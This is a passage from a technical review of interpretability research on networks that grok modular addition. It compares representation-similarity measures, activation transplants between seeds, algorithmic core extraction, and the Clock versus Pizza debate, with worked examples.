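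None of the three scores changes when we rotate either network's activations or scale them uniformly. The CCA score also stays the same under every other invertible linear map, because these maps don't change the span of X's columns. Kornblith and colleagues regard this as a weakness, and prove that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. With 100 inputs and 128 coordinates, for instance, two unrelated layers would normally get a perfect CCA score.

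The measures can give very different results, even for addition modulo 5. Suppose a network places the five answers on two circles, with frequency 1 in its first two coordinates and frequency 2 in the other two. Its output layer has one vector for each answer, which points at that answer's point. The last column of the table gives the number of answers that network B's output layer gets right when it is applied to network A's activations after a rotation.

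| Networks A and B | Procrustes score | Mean CCA | CKA | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a rotated copy of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| A's circles have radii 4 and 1, B's have radii 1 and 4 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.12 | 5 of 5 |
| A has only frequency 1, B has only frequency 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |

In the second row, no rotation makes the two drawings coincide, yet B still reads every answer correctly. Each circle adds 4 × 1 or 1 × 4 to the right answer's score, for a total of 8, while every wrong answer scores −2. CKA is low because it squares the singular values, which gives most of the weight to each network's larger circle, and those circles have different frequencies. CCA is perfect because a stretch removes the difference. In the third row, neither a rotation nor a stretch makes the drawings coincide.

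### Transplants between MLPs

The idea that separately trained networks differ by a rotation is older than the work on grokking. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that rotations aligned separately trained convolutional image networks well, and larger residual networks less well. Mehendale and Chopra tested it on grokked networks by transplanting activations. Their MLP has one hidden layer of 128 units that square their inputs, and it learns addition modulo 97 from 35 per cent of the table. For two seeds A and B, the test works as follows:

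1. Run both networks on A's 3,293 training inputs and find the rotation that brings A's hidden activations closest to B's.
2. Run A on its test inputs and rotate the resulting activations.
3. Multiply them by B's output matrix and count how often the highest output is the right answer.

| Source of the hidden activations | Map applied | Accuracy with a grokked network's output layer |
|---|---|---|
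| Another grokked seed | fitted rotation | 95.8% |
| Another grokked seed | none | 1.0% |
| Another grokked seed | random rotation | 0.9% |
| An untrained network | fitted rotation | 0.6% |
| A network trained on random labels | fitted rotation | 0.7% |
| A network that grokked multiplication | fitted rotation | 1.4% |

Guessing gives 1.03 per cent. B's output layer does no better than this on A's activations without a rotation, but classifies nearly all of them correctly with the right one. The controls make it very unlikely that the fit itself supplies the answers, even though the rotation has thousands of adjustable numbers. An untrained network's activations also depend on both inputs, and the fit has just as much freedom there, but accuracy stays below chance. The multiplication network shows that having grokked some task modulo 97 is not enough for the fit to succeed either.

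The method is also stricter than model stitching, in which researchers train a connecting layer between two networks, often to get the best accuracy on the task. A trained connection can succeed without matching the representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that connections between distant layers of small image networks could reach high accuracy, and suspected that the connections were producing different representations that still worked. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes connections that use cues neither network had used before. Mehendale and Chopra fit their rotation only to activations, not to accuracy, and it can't change the activations' lengths or the angles between them. When they fed a network's own activations from step 10,000 into its final output layer, the fitted rotation reduced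 accuracy from 36 per cent with no map to 25 per cent.

Still, Mehendale and Chopra's controls don't include a network that solves the same addition task by a different method. Such a network might pass the test too, as the look-up table in the pentagon example would. They don't compare the rotation with a general invertible map, which could show whether allowing stretches improves accuracy, and by how much. They report no transplant between their transformers, so the 95.8 per cent applies only to the MLPs.

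### Readable but not rotated copies

In the same experiments, the CKA between the hidden activations of grokked networks trained from different seeds, computed on all 9,409 inputs, averages 0.096. This seems to contradict the transplants, because rotated copies would score 1. Two untrained networks score 0.142, so by this measure training makes the networks slightly less alike. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the low score, because the small-sample bias that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes inflates similarity scores.

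Taken literally, the number means that the whole hidden layers are not rotated copies of one another. Networks trained from different seeds could still share a readable part, as in the second row of the modulo 5 table, where CKA was 0.12 and every answer was right. Two features of the MLPs suggest this explanation.

The seeds use mostly the same frequencies but in different proportions. In each seed, about 45 of the 48 possible frequencies together account for 99 per cent of the power in the first layer's weights. But the strongest frequencies overlap very little between seeds. Mehendale and Chopra report a Jaccard overlap (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both sets combined) of 0.05, while choosing five frequencies at random for each seed would give an average of about 0.06. Kornblith and colleagues favoured measures that emphasise large components because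 different seeds tend to share them in image networks, but in these MLPs the largest components differ between seeds.

The other feature is the unwanted waves that squaring produces. As in Gromov's construction, a squaring unit produces a wave in a + b, which encodes the answer, along with waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. The output layer can cancel these extra waves, but CKA includes them in full. Two networks trained from different seeds could therefore have closely matching waves in a + b and still get a low CKA score.

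The first layer gives further evidence against full copies. Mehendale and Chopra compared the subspaces spanned by the 60 strongest input directions of each seed's first weight matrix. The average cosine of the angles between these subspaces was 0.466, against 0.487 for random subspaces. All seeds receive the same 194 input coordinates, one for each possible value of a and of b, so the subspaces can be compared without first rotating them. If one first layer were a rotated copy of another, the two would have the same strongest input directions and the score would be 1. This evidence agrees with the CKA result but is weaker, because the cut at 60 of 128 directions is somewhat arbitrary in networks that use nearly all of them.

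Why should a rotation work as well as it does? If all 48 frequencies had the same strength, the inner product between the points for answers s and t would be

Σ cos(2πk(s − t)/97), summed over k = 1 to 48,

which is 48 when s = t and −½ otherwise. Every pair of different answers would then be equally far apart. With three answers this shape is an equilateral triangle, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron. We can always rotate one such figure onto another of the same size with any labels we like, since no pair of corners is special. Networks with nearly all the frequencies are close enough to this case for a rotation to match most of their answers.

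The squared-error loss probably pushes the MLPs to use every frequency because, as Mehendale and Chopra point out, its target contains them all equally. Leaving one out would change the outputs by about 14 per cent. Cross-entropy only requires the right answer to score highest, so a network trained with it can use just a few frequencies. The successful transplants may therefore be due as much to the training target as to any tendency of separate runs to find the same solution.

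Whole layers can match more closely in other networks. McCann reports that, for small transformers that track brackets, a fitted rotation accounts for 96.5 to 98.7 per cent of the variation in activations between separately trained copies. Those networks are not grokked, and the close fit does not settle whether tools carry over between them.

### Extracting an algorithmic core

If only part of a layer matters for the task, it makes sense to isolate that part before comparing networks trained from different seeds. Schiffman uses Algorithmic Core Extraction to look for directions along which the layer's activations both vary between inputs and affect the outputs.

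1. Record a layer's activations for N inputs as a matrix H, with one row per input, and subtract the average row.
2. At each input, compute how much every output would change if each coordinate of the activation changed slightly. These rates of change are called Jacobians. Stack them into a matrix J.
3. Multiply to get HJᵀ and find its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ. A large singular value marks a pattern that is both active and relevant to the output.
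4. Keep the r strongest patterns, which are the first r columns of U, and map them back into the layer with HᵀU_r. The space they span is the candidate core. Let Q be a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors that span it.
5. Test the core by intervention. Projecting an activation h onto the core gives QQᵀh. If the network still works with only this part, the core is sufficient. If accuracy falls to about chance when the network keeps only h − QQᵀh, the core is necessary.
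6. Write the activations in core coordinates, z = Qᵀh, and fit a matrix that predicts how z changes from one step of the task to the next.

Suppose activations vary by 10, 0.01 and 1 units along three directions, and the outputs respond to these directions with strengths 0.01, 10 and 1. Principal component analysis uses only variation, so it would select the first direction. A method based only on the output layer would select the second. The products of variation and strength are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so Schiffman's method selects the third.

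The extraction step doesn't depend on the layer's coordinates. If an invertible matrix M changes H to HM, the corresponding Jacobians are J(M⁻¹)ᵀ, and the product is still HMM⁻¹Jᵀ = HJᵀ. Unlike a rotation, a stretch can affect the intervention in step 5, because the intervention splits each activation into perpendicular parts and a stretch changes which directions are perpendicular. If one network is a stretched version of another with identical behaviour, their cores correspond, but the networks could respond differently when an analyst removes those cores.

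### What the Markov-chain cores share

Schiffman first applied the method to three one-layer transformers of width 64 that predict the next symbol in a sequence built from four symbols. The sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. The best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, and random guessing achieves 25 per cent. These networks don't grok, but they are a useful test of the method because the process that generates the sequence is known.

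All three networks had a three-dimensional core. Accuracy stayed at 74.8 per cent with only the core and fell to between 23.7 and 26.1 per cent without it. In a larger check with 12 seeds, removing three random directions did not reduce accuracy. This is good evidence that the networks rely on the core.

In the raw coordinates, cores from different seeds had an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the same subspace and 0 means perpendicular ones. The angles between them ranged from 75 to 90 degrees. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 3/64, or about 0.047, so the cores are about as far apart as we would expect if each seed had set its coordinates at random.

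CCA, by contrast, showed almost perfect agreement. Schiffman puts the average correlation near 0.99, while the correlations listed for each pair average between 0.975 and 0.985. The third correlation is the informative one, because the first two were fairly high even in the baselines. They averaged 0.89 and 0.65 for random three-dimensional subspaces, and 0.90 and 0.79 for cores extracted from untrained networks. The third was 0.95 for trained cores, 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for untrained networks. High correlation is also not enough to identify what a network uses. When Schiffman used CCA to select the three most correlated directions from the full activations, those directions were neither necessary nor sufficient.

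This agreement does not show that the cores are rotated copies. To predict the next symbol, a network only needs to distinguish the four possible current symbols. After centring, four points that do not lie in a plane span three dimensions, and an invertible linear map can carry any four such points onto any other four. The CCA score would therefore be perfect even if the points formed a regular tetrahedron in one network and a badly squashed one in the other. Kornblith and colleagues proved this limitation for small datasets, and the four distinct points here act as a small dataset.

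Schiffman's other comparison uses eigenvalues. A matrix's eigenvalues are the numbers, real or complex, by which it scales certain vectors, and they stay the same under every invertible change of basis. For each of the three networks, Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts each core activation from the previous one. All three matrices had eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i and a third between 0.48 and 0.51. The true process has eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50, leaving aside the eigenvalue 1 that every Markov chain has.

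The training data explain most of this close match. Let S be the matrix that carries each symbol's point to the next symbol's point in the cycle. From any point, the average next position is 0.75 times that point plus 0.25 times its successor, so the best-fitting matrix is 0.75I + 0.25S, where I is the identity matrix. Applying S four times returns every point to its start, and for four centred points the eigenvalues of S are i, −i and −1. The fitted matrix must therefore have eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5, however the four points are arranged. Any core that cleanly records the current symbol would pass this test. The experiment does establish that three separately trained networks each compress the relevant information into three dimensions and depend on those dimensions.

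### Cores for modular addition

In modular addition, the data do not determine the eigenvalues in this way. For the three transformers trained on addition modulo 53, Schiffman averaged the core activations for each answer c and fitted a matrix that moves the average for c to the average for c + 1. If the answers lie on a circle at frequency k, adding 1 turns the circle by 2πk/53, and the matrix has a pair of eigenvalues of size 1 at the angles 2πk/53 and −2πk/53. Eigenvalues of size less than 1 would shrink the points towards the centre with each step.

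Before grokking, the eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle, the set of complex numbers of size 1, and at grokking they moved onto it. Schiffman also fitted the matrix on some of the steps from c to c + 1 and tested it on a block of answers left out of the fit, to guard against merely memorising the sequence. The result was obtained without assuming a Fourier basis, and it supports the account that Nanda and colleagues reached by reading the weights.

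This kind of fit is more informative for a small core than for a large one. With about 15 dimensions for 53 answers, most arrangements of points would not allow a good shift matrix. The cores approach 50 dimensions after much longer training, and at that size a shift matrix would nearly fit almost any arrangement.

The angles of the eigenvalues give the networks' step sizes, which differed between seeds. Schiffman describes this as functional equivalence without structural identity. The difference also means that no rotation or other linear change of coordinates can align these cores. If an invertible linear map took each of one network's 53 average points to the point with the same label in another network, it would also transform one shift matrix into the other, and the two matrices would have the same eigenvalues, which they don't.

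### Why different frequencies rule out a rotation

In the opening example, the original pentagon has frequency 1 and the relabelled one has frequency 2. On a circle of radius 1, the inner product of the points for 0 and 1 is cos 72° = 0.309 at frequency 1 and cos 144° = −0.809 at frequency 2. Rotations preserve inner products, so no rotation can match the two pentagons label by label.

Allowing stretches doesn't help, for any prime p. Let k and l be two different frequencies, both between 1 and (p − 1)/2. The products of their cosines sum to

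Σ cos(2πka/p) cos(2πla/p) = ½ Σ cos(2π(k − l)a/p) + ½ Σ cos(2π(k + l)a/p),

where a runs from 0 to p − 1. Neither k − l nor k + l is a multiple of p, so both sums on the right cover complete turns and equal zero. The same holds for the other combinations of cosine and sine. In the notation used earlier, YᵀX = 0, which makes the Procrustes, CCA and CKA scores all zero. The linear map with the smallest squared error simply sends every point to the centre.

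Suppose we rotate one circle onto the other anyway and feed the result to the second network's output layer. A point at frequency k with label c lands nearest to the arrow for the answer mc + n, where n depends on the rotation and m is neither 0 nor 1 modulo p. This answer is correct only when mc + n ≡ c (mod p), which holds for exactly one label c. Leaving aside ties, every rotation therefore gives an accuracy of exactly 1/p, which is chance.

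Renaming the numbers does work, and it is how the second pentagon came from the first: the point for 2a became the point for a. Renaming preserves addition because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). For example, 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 1 = 3. In this sense, the two networks do the same thing with different names for the numbers, and one could say they agree up to a rotation and a renaming. This is a weaker claim than agreement up to a rotation alone, because a renaming changes which input is which, whereas a change of basis only changes how the network stores each input.

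Even this weaker claim usually fails for networks with several frequencies. Renaming the numbers by multiplying them all by m turns each frequency k into mk modulo p, with the same m for every frequency. Here k and p − k count as the same frequency. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers rely mainly on about four of the 48 frequencies. There are 194,580 ways to choose four from 48 but only 48 different renamings. If each seed's four frequencies were random, the chance that some renaming would turn one seed's set into another's would be at most 1 in about 4,000. About 70 per cent of pairs of seeds would share no frequency.

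Published results are consistent with this. No two of the three sets of key frequencies given earlier for Nanda and colleagues' networks overlap, so no linear map can align the parts of those networks' embeddings that matter for addition. Renaming cannot align them either, because the sets differ in size. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found a similar mismatch between architectures on addition modulo 97. Two MLPs with different activation functions shared the dominant frequencies 6 and 21, while a transformer put 98.5 per cent of its embedding's power into five components that included neither. All three networks used seed 0, so we can learn little from the comparison about how frequencies vary between seeds of one architecture.

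Two networks are rotated copies only if they have the same frequencies, at the same strengths, with the same angles between the circles. If only the strengths differ, an invertible map can align the networks but a rotation cannot. Schiffman's longest runs may come closest to meeting these conditions, because the number of active frequencies approaches the maximum of 26 in all three seeds. If the strengths also settled into the pattern that Schiffman derives from weight decay, separate seeds could become rotated copies long after they had grokked. Nobody has yet tested this, since Schiffman reports neither a Procrustes distance nor a CKA score for those networks.

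## Do networks that solve modular addition share one algorithm?

Two networks that add with different key frequencies may still use the same method. In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the method itself can vary. By changing only how a transformer's attention works, they obtained what they considered a second algorithm for modular addition. Two replies from 2025, which share most of their authors, argue that the two algorithms are the same. The dispute is partly about what happens inside these networks and partly about how similar two computations must be to count as the same algorithm.

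### Adding angles without multiplying

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Their Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which copies equally from both positions regardless of the input numbers. The embeddings formed circles in both models.

According to Zhong and colleagues, Model B runs the Clock, the procedure Nanda and colleagues had described, and uses attention to multiply the sines and cosines of a and b. Constant attention cannot multiply them. It can only add the two embeddings, and half their sum is the midpoint between two points on the circle. With w = 2πk/p as before, the midpoint is

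cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracket is the direction halfway between the angles of a and b, and the factor in front sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre and on which side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices, so Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Pizza.

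To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity about the side, because directions half a turn apart end up a full turn apart. ReLU neurons can do this approximately. Two of them produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and for any angle t

(|cos t| − |sin t|)(|cos t| + |sin t|) = cos²t − sin²t = cos 2t.

The second bracket always lies between 1 and 1.42, so |cos t| − |sin t| has the same sign as cos 2t and is at most 30 per cent smaller in magnitude. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives an approximation to sin 2t.

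In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, the two points at frequency 1 were (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). Their midpoint is (−0.562, −0.271). The first difference of absolute values is 0.562 − 0.271 = 0.291, and the second, taken along the turned axes, is 0.383. Used as coordinates, these differences give a point at an angle of 52.7 degrees. The right answer, 1, is at 51.4 degrees and its neighbours are at 0 and 102.9 degrees, so the approximation is accurate enough to identify the right answer.

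The two algorithms produce slightly different scores. The Clock gives a candidate c the score cos w(a + b − c). The Pizza gives it

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c),

which shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The next table shows the effect for four pairs whose answer modulo 7 is 1.

| Pair | Distance of the midpoint from the centre | Lead of the right answer over its neighbours, Pizza | Same lead, Clock |
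|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.901 | 0.339 | 0.377 |
| 3 + 5 | 0.623 | 0.235 | 0.377 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.377 |

A network that uses the Pizza can compensate with several circles, because two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Model A had six circles, three of which worked best on the pairs that the other three handled worst. It answered every pair correctly with all six circles, but only 32.8 per cent of them with just one circle left in its embedding.

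### Tests for the two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements to classify a trained network automatically.

**Gradient symmetry** is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over many triples (a, b, c). If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two gradients are identical, so its gradient symmetry is 1. For a perfect Clock, the gradients are unit vectors at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to 0 over all pairs. The measured values were 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B.

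**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A perfect Pizza with one circle has a distance irrelevance of 0, because the difference completely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Zhong and colleagues treat this measure as the decisive test for the Pizza, with typical values below 0.4 for the Pizza and above 0.4 for the Clock.

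Both measurements have weaknesses. Constant attention weights the two embeddings equally, so much of Model A's gradient symmetry comes from its architecture rather than from what it learned. A perfect Clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair, so its distance irrelevance is zero divided by zero, and in a real Clock network the measurement can only reflect departures from that constant score.

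The scores from single circles are better evidence. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model A's embedding, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in all its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With one circle, Model A's accuracy also dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

To see how the architecture determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate between 0 and 1, which mixes constant attention with ordinary attention. In one-layer transformers, the tests classed networks with low rates as Pizza and those with high rates as Clock. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. They call the transition sharp, but they also found networks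 with intermediate values on the tests, which might use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

This classification covers only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Such networks made up 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The appendices to *The Clock and the Pizza* report that a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training in a network with full attention, then gradually faded. So the two algorithms, if they are distinct, can appear one after the other in the same run.

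### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that MLPs and transformers all follow one general scheme, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. When a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor other than 1, this theorem lets us find a number from its remainders after division by each factor. Modulo 6, for example, a remainder of 1 after division by 2 narrows the number to {1, 3, 5}, and a remainder of 2 after division by 3 narrows it to {2, 5}, so the number is 5. Sets like these, which contain all the numbers with a given remainder, are called cosets.

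Waves can pick out cosets. Modulo 6, a wave with frequency 3 takes one value on all the even numbers and another on all the odd ones. Modulo a prime, however, no wave repeats before it has gone through every number, so there are no smaller remainders to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers on which a wave has similar values. At frequency k, they find the step d for which kd leaves remainder 1 modulo p. Moving from a number c to c + d changes the wave's angle by the smallest possible amount. An approximate coset is a run of such steps,

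{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

where k₁ and k₂ say how far the run extends on each side.

With p = 7 and the right answer 1, the steps for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 5. Taking one step each way gives these sets:

- {0, 1, 2} at frequency 1;
- {4, 1, 5} at frequency 2;
- {3, 1, 6} at frequency 3.

Only 1 belongs to more than one of these sets. A network adds the waves instead of intersecting the sets explicitly, and the right answer gets the highest total because it is the only number near the peak of every wave. The waves are those in the earlier table of scores modulo 7, and each set contains exactly the numbers with positive scores at its frequency.

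The analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem is loose when the modulus is prime. The remainder after division by 2 is not enough to identify a number modulo 6, but a single frequency modulo a prime is enough to give the right answer the highest score. Further frequencies only widen its margin over the other answers. McCracken and colleagues accept that single-frequency solutions exist but report that they are rare.

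They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. For a network with m random, equally weighted frequencies, they calculate that the correct answer has at least a 50 per cent chance of leading every wrong answer by about 0.16m once m exceeds the natural logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, that logarithm is 4.7, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five key frequencies. The derivation replaces cosines with a parabola that is accurate only near their peaks, so the result is better treated as an estimate than a strict bound. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to about 4,000 in transformers and 5,000 in MLPs.

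Their main evidence comes from fitting waves to neurons. They call a neuron simple if its input, before ReLU, has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

with one frequency and two phases, φ and ψ. To measure how well this fits, they trained 500 one-layer networks for each of three architectures (an MLP and transformers with constant and ordinary attention) at each of four widths. That comes to 6,000 networks. A single wave in a and another in b fitted most neurons well, and the fit improved with width.

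In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained networks with one to four layers, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and ten seeds for each. When they replaced the neurons with their fitted formulas, all ten networks kept perfect accuracy across large parts of the range of settings. In transformers, only the first layer consisted of simple neurons, and the formulas for many neurons in later layers also needed waves in a + b.

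These results strongly support the claim that neurons in these networks follow waves. They are weaker evidence for approximate cosets because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, every sinusoidal neuron is active on an approximate coset by definition. The definition even allows a set that contains all the numbers. A more informative test used 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist. All the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, although individual networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others.

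The general scheme also has an exception among the networks it describes. In an MLP with one hidden layer that receives its inputs as separate symbols, without a learned embedding, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus rather than close to its logarithm. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

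This reply's treatment of Clock and Pizza is mainly a proposal about terminology. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the waves. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a network of links level by level and is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the pending items in a queue or a linked list.

### Comparing the shapes

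In the second reply, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. They tested this by studying neurons in groups.

They recorded each neuron's input, before ReLU, for all 59² pairs (a, b) and used a Fourier transform to find its main frequency. They then grouped neurons with the same main frequency. For each pair, the group's inputs are the coordinates of one point, so a group of 100 neurons gives 3,481 points in 100 dimensions. The shape of this cloud shows what the group as a whole represents.

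For simple neurons, the phases determine the shape. Expanding the formula gives

cos φ cos wa − sin φ sin wa + cos ψ cos wb − sin ψ sin wb.

If the phases φ and ψ are unrelated across the group, the neurons' inputs combine four independent quantities: the cosine and sine of wa, and those of wb. The cloud then records a position on one circle and a position on another. The set of all such pairs of positions is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the formula simplifies to

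cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

The only two quantities left are the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm, so the cloud is a disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures: the two kinds of transformer, MLP-Add, which adds the embeddings before its hidden layer, and MLP-Concat, which passes them on side by side with separate weights. They also analysed Model A and Model B, which they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' repository. In the groups they plotted from both models, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Model B, the standard example of a Clock, therefore had a disc in its first layer, as did Model A, the Pizza network. For MLP-Concat, four directions each accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation, as expected for a torus.

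To see whether this was typical, they found the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most strongly. If φ = ψ, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b. The paper gives the sample size as 703 networks, in one place as the total and in another as the number for each architecture. They compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic whose true value is zero for identical distributions.

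| Architectures compared | Discrepancy between the locations of peak activation |
|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.10 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.12 |
| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.17 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.20 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.29 |

The two kinds of transformer are by far the most alike. They are not identical, since even the smallest difference was statistically significant.

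For deeper networks, the team used Betti numbers to count holes. The first three count a shape's separate pieces, independent loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). The persistent homology algorithm estimates these numbers from a cloud of points by joining points at increasing distances and checking which holes last. Across 100 seeds for each architecture and depth, the first layer was mostly a disc in MLP-Add and both transformers, and a torus in MLP-Concat. Later layers were discs or circles. The scores formed a circle or a ring with some thickness, though the method sometimes misread a ring with a small hole as a disc.

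Topology is a permissive standard for comparing networks because Betti numbers do not depend on where each number sits on the circle. Groups with different frequencies can have the same Betti numbers even though no rotation aligns them. For the plots, the team also renamed the numbers separately for each group so that every group appeared to have frequency 1. A single renaming for the whole network would have to apply to every group in the same way. The study therefore compares the individual parts of two networks, but not how those parts fit together.

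### What the evidence leaves of the Clock

The theorem behind these shapes assumes simple neurons, which rules out the Clock. A simple neuron's input is a function of a plus a function of b, so it never contains the product that the Clock gets from attention. Whether the Clock occurs in practice therefore depends on how closely the neurons of real transformers fit this form.

The quadratic fits of Nanda and colleagues don't rule out simple neurons, because the fits describe activations after ReLU, and ReLU creates products of sines and cosines by itself. For a simple neuron with no constant offset, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of its frequency accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variation in its output. We would therefore expect a good quadratic fit whether the multiplication happened in attention or in the MLP.

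A similar calculation explains the tests. Suppose a group has many simple neurons with evenly spread phases, and each neuron's output weights follow a wave with phase φ + ψ. If φ = ψ throughout, averaging over the neurons gives the score

(2/3π) · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c),

which is the Pizza's formula. If φ and ψ are independent, the first cosine averages out and leaves

(4/3π²) · cos w(a + b − c),

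which is the Clock's formula, although this network has no attention and multiplies nothing directly. So the absence of the Pizza's extra factor does not show that a network runs the Clock. In agreement with this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that MLP-Concat had low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, the combination that Zhong and colleagues associate with the Clock. They conclude that the tests measure whether the two phases are equal.

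Still, some evidence supports a real difference between the transformers. In the critics' own comparison, transformers with the two kinds of attention had clearly different distributions of gradient symmetry, with a discrepancy of 0.78, although some individual networks overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention had inputs that included a second-order wave in a + b, and they describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity. Attention also seems to do some of the multiplying in Nanda and colleagues' network, though only at two of the five key frequencies.

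These findings suggest that transformers with ordinary attention run a mixture of the Clock and the Pizza. Their MLPs appear to form most of the products, as in the Pizza, and attention forms the rest. Model B's gradient symmetry of 0.33 is consistent with this, since it is well above the 0 of a perfect Clock and far below Model A's 0.99.

Two findings about the same saved network, Model B, still conflict. Zhong and colleagues found that its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc, with the strongest activations near a = b, and infer that the network's scores do depend on the difference. The few second-order neurons might even out the scores, but neither paper tests this. One could fix Model B's attention weights at their averages and measure its accuracy, which should drop sharply if attention does the essential multiplication.

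It is also unclear how far the replies apply to networks that grok after a long delay. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their networks on 90 per cent of the table with very weak weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent and strong weight decay. These differences could affect how much a network relies on attention.

### Square waves instead of cosines

Even the shape of the waves can differ between networks. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained MLPs with 256 ReLU neurons on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. The input weights of most neurons were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. Values in between appeared only near the jumps. The pattern held across 15 seeds.

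The waves learned by Swaroop's widest networks lie between a square wave and a cosine. A perfect square wave has a component at three times its main frequency with a third of the main strength, while a cosine has none. In these networks, that component had 0.22 times the main strength.

If two square waves take only the values 1 and −1, a neuron that adds them has an input of 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU passes only the 2. Square waves therefore suit ReLU, because the neuron is active exactly when a is in one set of numbers and b is in another. These sets are approximate cosets, so the vocabulary of McCracken and colleagues describes this MLP more naturally than it describes networks with smooth waves.

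Swaroop also built networks from ideal waves, without training, to see which shape works better. With 128 hidden neurons, the average accuracies were:

| Input weights and output weights | ReLU | Squaring units |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and cosine | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| Square and cosine | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| Square and square | 65.1% | 94.1% |

Square input waves are slightly better with ReLU, and cosines are slightly better with squaring units. This may be why training produces different wave shapes for the two, but the experiment doesn't show that accuracy causes the difference.

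The relation between the phases varied much less than the shape. In the neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, with a correlation of 0.9986. Gromov had found the same relation with smooth waves. The relation also held with two smooth activation functions similar to ReLU, and with squaring units once Swaroop excluded the inactive neurons.

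Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, seemed to be an exception. They reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, but many of their output phases were off by half a turn. Swaroop suggests that their algorithm is somewhat different and leaves the question open. The symmetry of tanh may explain the half-turns. Shifting both input waves by half a turn reverses the sign of a tanh neuron's output but leaves cos w(a + b) unchanged, so the neuron cannot produce a wave in a + b without a constant offset. With an offset it can, and reversing the offset's sign reverses the sign of the wave, which shifts it by half a turn. If so, the tanh networks add angles in much the same way as the others.

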